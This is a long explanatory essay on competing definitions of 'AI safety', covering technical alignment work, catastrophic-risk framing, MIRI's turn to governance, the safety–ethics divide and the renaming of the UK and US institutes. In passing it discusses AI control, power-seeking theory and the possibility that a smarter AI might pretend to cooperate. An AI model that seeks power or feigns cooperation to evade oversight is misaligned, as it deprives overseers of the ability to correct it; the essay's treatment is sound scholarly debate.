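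- **Assurance**, as the Singapore researchers use the word, is the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended. One of its tools is formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification.
- **Uncertainty quantification**, which appears in the LessWrong list *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, estimates how confident a model should be. If a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on 70% of them.
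- **AI control** assumes that alignment may have failed. Shah and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can reach and watching what it does.

Some of this work is necessary because successful alignment can still leave people in danger. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since a system that obeys its operator will also obey a malicious one. They therefore think robustness, control and especially good governance are essential.

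Christiano's definition is also hard to test, because it refers to what an AI is trying to do. The 2025 Singapore document notes that scientists still largely don't know what goals or values, if any, today's leading models have. It says that in practice researchers work on making AI *behave* as intended, which is easier to measure.

### What the definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a boundary based on engineering methods mainly because it excludes work long counted as part of the field. One example is the theory of power-seeking. According to this theory, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system may try to gain power whatever its ultimate goal. Philosophers can develop this argument without training a model or testing a component. The boundary would also exclude proposals to license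 AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

The exclusion is only partial, because engineers can test whether a particular model seeks power. MACHIAVELLI, one of the benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study, measures this in text-based adventure games. Both Singapore documents also call for research on whether models will undermine human control. The general theory remains excluded, although it is a large part of why anyone thought of running such tests. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed MIRI among neighbouring communities and described its work as more philosophical than their own.

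Defenders of the technical definition can reply that theory and policy may be valuable without being called AI safety, just as a physicist can support arms control without calling it physics. The people who draw the narrow boundary have mostly said that work outside it matters. Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on policy, Hendrycks and colleagues call it "integral to safe deployment", and Shah and colleagues describe technical solutions as "only half of the picture". The 2026 Singapore document adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

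This reply works well for licensing proposals, which already belong to AI governance. It is weaker for the theory of power-seeking, which is neither machine learning nor policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the field to include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, point out that a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom officials consult. Under the technical definition, people who work on power-seeking could lose funding and no longer be consulted, even if nobody has shown that they are wrong.

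## AI safety as everything that lowers the risk of catastrophe

People who define AI safety by catastrophic risk classify work by the danger it might reduce, whatever its method. Their definition includes the theory of power-seeking and an engineer's study of the inside of a neural network, as well as a proposal to license AI models and a lawyer's work drafting a treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes terms on which countries would halt progress towards AI far more capable than any human. The paper comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which describes the core of the agreement as a limit on the scale of AI training, along with restrictions on some AI research. The agreement is meant to guard against a misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability and misuse by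 malicious people. Better alignment would directly reduce only the danger of misalignment.

### Who uses the term this way

AISafety.info is a website where specialists and volunteers explain the dangers of AI to newcomers. Its page *What is AI safety?* lists alignment, policy and governance, and strategy and forecasting as kinds of AI safety work, and says that outreach and education sometimes count too. *AI risk*, an entry in a wiki for the effective altruism movement, has almost the same list.

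The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is narrower because it covers only research. It includes work on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and on which kinds of research could make one less likely. Arguing that the field has chosen the wrong technical problems would count, even without an experiment, but campaigning for a treaty would not.

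Other organisations' work shows that they hold the broad view. Dan Hendrycks, first author on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, also directs the Center for AI Safety. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he called for new institutions and compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, published Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* after the American elections of November 2026. Wiblin's suggestions include protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and cracking down on chip smuggling, neither of which would change how a model behaves.

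Some of these organisations focus on only part of what their definition covers. According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the site focuses on future systems that could outsmart humans and cause extinction by acting against their designers' intentions. This focus excludes an AI that follows a human's orders to do harm.

### Why alignment would not be enough

The argument for such a broad definition is that other causes of catastrophe would remain after alignment was solved. They would remain even if a company built an AI that was far more capable than any person and did whatever its operator wanted.

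Even an aligned AI needs an operator, and Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't specify who that should be. The question of who should be trusted to steer a superintelligence if alignment were solved came up in the podcast Clearer Thinking's interview with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials who will obey, and they sometimes refuse. An obedient AI could do their jobs without refusing. If the resulting regime were permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

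Competition can also raise the risk, because a method for aligning AI only helps if developers use it, and a company that spends six months on extra checks may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (text in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). How much this pressure explains what companies do is disputed.

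Then there is misuse, the danger that worried Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung: an obedient AI would also obey a terrorist who wanted a biological weapon.

The last route is slower and requires no one to intend harm. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger summarises an argument about "gradual disempowerment", in which AIs end up aligned with institutions, such as companies, whose basic aim is profit. A firm might replace its staff and then its managers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments might do the same with officials. This could happen even if every system obeyed its owner. Institutions treat people well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI would reduce that need. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in early December 2026 that many people who oppose handing the future to AI now also recognise how strong the pressure to do so would be. Mowshowitz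 argued that saying "handover is not the plan" is not itself a plan.

One reply is that a superintelligence would be too powerful to restrain, so making it safe means getting it on humanity's side. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* gives this as the reason some people equate alignment with the whole problem. The reply is partly convincing if "alignment" means alignment with good values, because an AI with good values would refuse both the dictator and the terrorist. But somebody would have to choose to build that AI instead of an obedient one, and companies and governments have obvious reasons to prefer obedience. Competition would also affect that choice. The reply therefore doesn't defeat the argument, though the argument is strongest against people who think an obedient AI is enough.

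Defenders of the technical definition can accept every step of this argument and still reject the broad name. The case for that name also depends on the claim that people who hear only about alignment will forget the other ways to lower the risk of catastrophe.

### What people miss when they call an AI "aligned"

Krueger thinks researchers already forget this when they treat solving alignment as the same thing as preventing terrible outcomes, because they then assume away coups and disempowerment. Krueger lists four other confusions that the word encourages.

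People confuse alignment with assurance, which here means being able to tell whether an AI is trustworthy. Developers train an AI by trial and error instead of programming its goals directly. Krueger compares this to giving a dog treats for doing tricks. It is hard to know afterwards what goals the AI has learned, so a company that calls its model aligned is reporting that the model seems aligned to its staff.

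Talk of "solving" alignment also suggests that it is either done or not done. No AI has ever been perfectly aligned, so Krueger would rather ask how aligned an AI needs to be, and says nobody knows.

A third confusion is between intent alignment and value alignment. Krueger uses "intent alignment" more loosely than Christiano, for any AI that behaves as intended. A translation app can meet Krueger's standard without sharing anyone's values. An agent that acts unasked on its guesses about what its user would want next needs a much better grasp of its user's values. If people give such an agent great power and its values turn out slightly wrong, they may be unable to take the power back. Researchers who report that a model is "pretty aligned" often mean something closer to intent alignment in Krueger's sense.

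Today's safety techniques might not work on superintelligence, though people may assume they will. A smarter AI might pretend to cooperate. Companies also plan to have AI build its own successors, which could work so differently that they would need new safety methods.

Krueger says that all of these confusions make the situation look better than it is. That seems right for most of them. A possible exception is the question of how much alignment is enough, since for some uses a system with limited powers may be safe even if its values are imperfect.

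### MIRI's change of course

MIRI took up non-technical work because its leaders decided that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time, though they thought it mattered as much as ever.

MIRI had changed strategy before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon concluded that this assumption was wrong. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed".

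In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organization had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

Bourgon explained both changes in the announcement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some people at MIRI had expected, and in a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday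 was. Even so, Bourgon thought policy work "very unlikely to save us" and chose it because every other plan looked worse.

Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run. She thought technical arguments for regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, ideally backed by experiments, were needed more than philosophy for the public. One reader objected that only perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists, for comparison, spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they had the wrong concepts.

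The reader's point is a good one against anyone certain that alignment can't be solved soon. It is less effective against MIRI's choice, since even a sudden breakthrough might come too late. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than their institute. They thought humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment.

By December 2025, MIRI had moved almost entirely from alignment research to communications and governance. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven people, a governance team, and only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with the largest share, $3.2 million, going to outreach.

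MIRI now wants a global halt to AI development, which its governance team judged the only one of four policy scenarios without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. On its website, MIRI says that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that development should stop until somebody solves alignment. It still does some technical work of another kind. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the governance team had six papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference that summer. MIRI has largely left the field it helped to found if "AI safety" means technical research, but has only changed its methods if the term covers everything that lowers the risk of catastrophe.

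### The rival labels

People who mean catastrophe have tried several names that would make this clearer.

**"AGI safety"** specifies the kind of system, so it excludes self-driving cars. In *Branding*, Byrnes preferred the term partly because it also covers attempts to confine an AI or limit it to one task. Byrnes would keep "alignment" for values, but found the word misleading even there. For example, if love is a human value, an aligned AI should presumably help people fall in love, not fall in love itself.

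**"AI existential safety"** specifies the size of the harm. A specialised program that helped somebody design a pandemic could be an existential danger without being AGI. An AGI that emptied one bank account would be a smaller problem. "Existential safety" is therefore a more accurate name than "AGI safety" for the catastrophic-risk definition, but people tend to take it to mean only extinction and overlook other permanent losses, such as a dictatorship that never ends.

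**"AI risk"** refers to the danger rather than the work of reducing it, which lets people discuss the problem before they agree on what to do. Yudkowsky dislikes the term because it sounds too uncertain. If an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, he said in a podcast that MIRI (2025) reported in its newsletter, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk". The comparison works only for people who share his confidence, and "risk" is the right word for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10%.

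**"AI notkilleveryoneism"** began as a joke, but Yudkowsky and others wanted a name that nobody could stretch to cover smaller problems. AISafety.info illustrates the need with a Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant "the effect on jobs". The joke name would have prevented that misunderstanding, but a government department is unlikely to adopt it, and it leaves out catastrophes that people survive.

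### A general word for one community's concern

The main objection to the catastrophic-risk definition is that one community has taken over a general word. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, defines AI safety as a field concerned with preventing harmful consequences from the use of AI systems, a definition that includes harms short of catastrophe. AISafety.info starts with an equally general definition, "preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm", then narrows its focus to existential risk. Someone studying medical errors by AI may reasonably feel misled by an "AI safety" fund that pays only for work on extinction. AI ethics researchers have also complained that the focus on existential risk comes at the expense of people AI is harming now.

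Defenders reply that extinction deserves special attention because it would be so much worse than other harms, and that a general word makes the risk of extinction easy to ignore. Blumenthal's remark supports the second point. Defenders can add that people can address one danger without neglecting the others. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it is crucial to address the harms people already suffer, and Hendrycks wanted governments to confront the risk of extinction while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use.

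These are good reasons to work on preventing extinction, but weaker reasons to call that work simply "AI safety", since the more precise term "AI existential safety" is available. The narrow use also fits a little awkwardly with MIRI's own practice. Its daily news service, AI StopWatch, covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction, partly in the hope that readers interested in those subjects will become interested in the long-term danger. If the harms people already suffer are serious enough to attract those readers, there is a case for calling work to prevent those harms safety too.

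## AI safety as the prevention of all harm from AI

Under the all-harms definition, a biased hiring program and an AI that escapes human control are both safety problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most detailed case for this view. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. A project with that aim counts even if it fails. They apply the definition only to research, so a study of how to regulate facial recognition would qualify, but a protest march against the technology would not.

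They expect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if shown it, but in practice these researchers often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. According to the Alignment Forum's welcome page, for example, the site exists mainly because powerful misaligned AIs may be the greatest risk civilization has faced.

### What a definition should do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" should mean, rather than what people mean by it now, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They propose that a good concept should explain why the central research in AI safety belongs to one field and should help reduce the harm that AI does. They compare their definition with two narrower ones, one that limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems and another that limits it to the methods of safety engineering.

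Their argument about the first purpose starts from the daily work of technical researchers, who mostly run experiments on existing models. Interpretability and robustness research work in much the same way whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Some catastrophes would also be larger versions of familiar harms. If AI permanently destroyed democracy, it might do so through the kind of misinformation that social scientists already study. A definition based on catastrophe would therefore split up research that belongs together, and one based on engineering would exclude the theory of power-seeking. A definition broader than harm prevention would include projects with no common aim.

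This is convincing about methods but less so about dangers. A chatbot that insults people poses a different kind of danger from an AI that hides its goals from its developers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents, so it would be surprising if every such harm had an analogue in research on bias.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first funds projects according to how much harm they are likely to prevent and chooses its expert advisers in the same way. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it passes over a cheap remedy for a harm people suffer today. The third considers only engineering, so it overlooks useful theory. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm.

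They also describe how the catastrophic definition can exclude people. Two teams might run similar experiments on a current model, but only one might explain how its results apply to superintelligence. If only that team's paper counts as AI safety, membership of the field depends partly on sharing a belief about the future. Companies could also exploit this definition by talking about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products they already sell.

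They therefore recommend that researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders be open to projects with no mention of extinction.

### Would a wider field prevent more harm?

The argument about the second purpose comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first imaginary community prevents the most harm because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by the harm they would prevent. A definition of the field determines only which projects are eligible, not how they are ranked, so a broadly defined field could still fund projects according to fashion.

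The comparison also leaves out the work of other groups. A cancer charity can reject every proposal on heart disease without leaving patients worse off, so long as another charity funds heart research. AI ethics, the research community centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social effects of AI, has its own conferences, so a separate safety field that concentrates on catastrophe might be a sensible division of labour.

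This objection doesn't refute the claim about influence. Officials who invite "AI safety experts" to advise on a law will hear from whoever the label covers, and they may believe they have heard about every serious danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the claim mainly with general observations about how academic disciplines work. The claim is plausible, but these observations don't measure how much harm a narrow label does.

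Critics of Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry mainly that a wider field would dilute work on rare disasters. The two reply that this work would lose only its *automatic* priority. They say projects should be ranked by how much harm they prevent, so work on rare disasters would still come first if it prevented the most, though they suspect it doesn't.

That reply depends on people being able to judge merit. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills ten million people. Research that cut the risk by a tenth would save 1,000 lives a year on average, but most decades would pass without a disaster, and nobody could point to a life saved. A committee might well prefer a project that visibly saves 500 people a year. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to assess when the systems already exist, which makes the problem worse for their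 position. A wider field could reserve some money for rare disasters, but then it would need a boundary much like the one they want to remove.

### Power, legitimacy and justice

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the breadth of "harm" does not make the definition empty, because plenty of research on AI would remain outside it, including much of the work on power and legitimacy. For example, if a city allocated public housing with an accurate program and nobody ended up worse off, residents could still ask who authorised the program and how they could challenge its decisions.

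Defining AI safety as the prevention of harm leaves out justice for people whom AI has already harmed, which is a separate aim from preventing future harm. A city that uses an AI program to screen applicants, for instance, may owe a rejected applicant an explanation, even if giving one does nothing to improve the program. The definition also leaves out research on how AI could make life better, such as by enabling new forms of political representation.

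Even if everybody adopted the all-harms definition, AI ethics would keep some subjects of its own, though the line between it and AI safety can be very fine. Safety would include research on how to stop a company from using AI to concentrate power, but mostly not research on who ought to hold that power.

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued that safety should include more of these questions. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they thought the prevailing technical agenda could not settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern a technology that might transform society. They warned that, without checks, people use advanced technology to gain wealth or power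 even when this damages democracy, human rights and social justice. They believed that making advanced AI safe requires dealing with those dangers too.

Lazar and Nelson called for "sociotechnical" safety, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying the risks of an AI system as part of the wider social systems around it. The safety of a hospital's diagnostic program, for example, depends on its error rate, but also on whether doctors can spot a biased recommendation and whether managers are using the program to make up for a shortage of staff. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, lists both among the things a safety engineer has to consider.

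The question in the editorial's title arises even in engineering. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli calls deciding which risks are unacceptable a social question, to be answered with the people who bear the risk or their representatives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition doesn't include the word "unacceptable", but anyone using the definition to rank projects would still have to decide how a wrongful arrest compares with a lost job.

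The sociotechnical view had some success. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The committee that advised the White House on AI recommended that the new US AI Safety Institute treat safety as "an expansive field". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reported that safety researchers had responded to their critics by taking up technical AI governance and system safety.

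### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what researchers had written to try to settle part of the argument. They worried that tying "AI safety" to existential risk would exclude researchers with other motives and mislead the public. It might also lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic literature for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

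Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight groups by kind of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier less accurate. The next largest concerned a lack of monitoring. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which included the few papers directly about existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on making technology reliable, and that its definition should allow for many motives.

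The search terms partly explain this result, because a search for "robust" finds many papers about noisy data. The review also left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. Their sample is three years old, so it misses most research on today's models.

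The review is good evidence that published safety research was never only about extinction. It is much weaker evidence for defining AI safety as the prevention of all harm from AI, because the search terms did not include "fair" or "bias". Most of the 383 papers would easily fit the technical definition.

### Concept creep

Some researchers think the meaning of "safety" has already broadened considerably. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) draws on the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that concepts to do with harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The term later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also came to include milder behaviour, such as unrepeated or unintentional acts, which he calls vertical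 creep.

Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the starting point of safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Industrial standards for electronics and cars use this idea, and harm to health has traditionally meant injury, death and severe psychological damage.

The meaning of "AI safety" has since broadened horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as lending programs that put one racial group at a disadvantage. It has also broadened vertically to include milder psychological harms, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot.

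People who complain that bias researchers have stretched the word "safety" are often worried about extinction, but Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as a stretch of the word too. However, researchers worried about superhuman AI were using the phrase "AI safety" by 2011. If that usage is the starting point, existential risk is close to the original meaning and fair lending is a later addition.

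Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the creep is good or bad overall. One benefit is that developers may look for more kinds of harm and notice how they interact. Another is that safety cases have to be more explicit. The maker of a companion chatbot now has to specify whether "safe" covers emotional dependence as well as, say, instructions for self-harm.

Defining safety this broadly overloads the term and causes quarrels over who belongs in the field. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Combining different values can also hide the trade-offs between them. If a single safety score includes fairness, it may rise while either fairness or another part of safety gets worse.

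*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) proposes a compromise that adds psychological harm to the traditional list, partly because of experience with social media, but leaves out systemic harm because current safety methods can't handle it. This is a sensible rule for an engineer who has to sign off a product, but it is less suitable as a boundary for research, because researchers have reason to study important harms that the methods can't yet deal with.

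### The case for separate names

Reed Albergotti (2024), the technology editor of Semafor, made a more practical objection in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He compared AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects Americans from physical harm at work. If the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check every product that businesses made and cut carbon emissions, he argued, it could not do all of this well, and nor could any other organisation. He concluded that people should not use one term for such a wide range of work. He also feared that disputes about diversity would damage support for work on bioweapons.

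Yudkowsky told Semafor that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks' AI systems grant loans fairly are different problems that need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name the particular concern: "If you’re talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

Aguirre's advice is good whichever definition one prefers. The comparison with workplace safety is weaker, because problems that share the word "safety" don't need to be handled by the same agency. Governments have separate bodies for food, road and workplace safety.

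Nelson replied that the term had always covered a mixture of issues and that the British government had tried to narrow it. American policy, she said, included teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. She was right about American policy at the time. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes a November 2023 speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Nelson's claim about the term's history is less convincing. Academics and technology companies had worked on harmful algorithms for years, but Albergotti reports that until recently people who studied bias and surveillance saw their field as separate from AI safety.

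### The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics

Safety researchers and ethics researchers often explain the same failure differently. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a safety researcher may say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, which was to imitate past decisions. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask why the past decisions were unfair, who chose to automate them and whether the company should be using such a program at all. Safety researchers commonly complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model, while ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening.

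This distraction argument became prominent in 2023. In June, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply. The argument is that researchers, money and politicians' time are limited, so whatever goes to a speculative disaster is unavailable to help, for example, someone the police arrested because of a faulty face-recognition system.

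Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

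The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, so it might have been a sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms, but it did not recur in the third, larger experiment. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

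This is good evidence against one version of the argument, but it doesn't address the version about money and political attention. Even if people can worry about two things at once, a foundation can't spend the same money on both. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues found the claim of distraction in politics largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who acted on present-day problems while remaining critical of proposals about future ones. Nobody in this debate has shown what funders would have supported if they had never heard of existential risk.

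Some people on the safety side have a distraction argument of their own. Yudkowsky told Semafor he suspected that bias researchers were broadening every term for anti-extinction work in order to kill that work. His suspicion fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini poorly, because they want research on catastrophe to compete for priority on its merits.

In an article that Data & Society summarises, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that if people can't prevent discrimination and disinformation by today's AI, they are badly prepared to control anything worse. This seems right about institutions. A regulator that has never inspected a lending program will probably struggle to oversee a superintelligence. The argument is less clearly right about technical research, because researchers might learn nothing about deception by AI from fixing biased lending.

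### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between safety and ethics research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They selected 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, first using keywords and then a language model. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only keywords from the safety list, "pure ethics" if it matched only keywords from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors by adding up the scores of their papers.

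They report that 83.1% of links between co-authors are within one camp, and about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Both numbers suggest a wider divide than their data support.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. The headline figure of 83.1% appears to leave them out, although they are the people most likely to connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Those percentages imply about 2.8 links between safety authors and 2.1 between ethics authors for every link across the divide. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 links within a camp, which gives 83.1% without counting any links to mixed authors. But one stray keyword was enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% probably exaggerates how many people work on both.

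The detailed results on bridging are about authors, although the summary refers to papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration comes from a few people writing papers with many others, as they would in almost any field.

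The number of co-authorship steps between two authors is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are at least as far from one another as they are from safety researchers.

The study also provides little evidence about governance. It covers only conference papers, while much policy research appears in reports and journals. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a proposal to regulate AI in order to prevent extinction could count as ethics.

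In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. It scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field.

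Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they give their lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field. Most specialised papers have no reason to mention it. Somebody who tests a credit-scoring formula for bias, for example, need not discuss superintelligence. The small number of attacks is more informative, since it suggests that the public quarrel takes up very little of the research.

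They also found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. They recommend joint work on these problems but do not insist that the communities merge, partly because separate groups may pursue ideas that a merged group would drop. This proposal is more modest than the single field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. It is also easier to achieve, because ethics and safety researchers can design an audit together without agreeing on what to call it.

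## Security instead of safety, and opponents of the term

When the UK government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it understood safety almost as broadly as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do. According to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later, and a research consortium attached to it did the same in May 2026. Some work stopped as a result, though less than one might expect from the new names.

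### Britain's institute

The ministry for science and technology (DSIT) published the original plan in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set four priorities for testing models.

| Priority in 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Help with attacks, such as cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Harm to society, including bias, privacy and manipulation | Bias dropped, some work on manipulation kept |
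| Weak safeguards and poor cybersecurity | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept |

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the change. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Freedom of speech had not been one of the four priorities, so ruling it out probably reassured people worried about censorship without ending any programme.

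Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias as a topic. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, although the 2023 paper put both safety and security in scope. The timing also suggests a political motive. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's announcement, made days after a summit in Paris, with the American government's message that countries should be less risk-averse about AI.

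Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that other programmes, including a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. The institute would still study dangers that come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so Britain counts loss of control as a security problem.

The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. That December its researchers and outside colleagues published a study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, of how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Manipulation had been on the 2023 list of harms to society, so the institute partly kept even that priority.

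### The American institute and its consortium

The change went further in the United States. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In 2024 NIST gave it two founding principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The institute's mission covered risks to individual rights as well as to public safety and national security.

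Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had long used national security to disguise "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd, because the institute had no power to regulate anyone and the new centre would also judge AI by national security standards.

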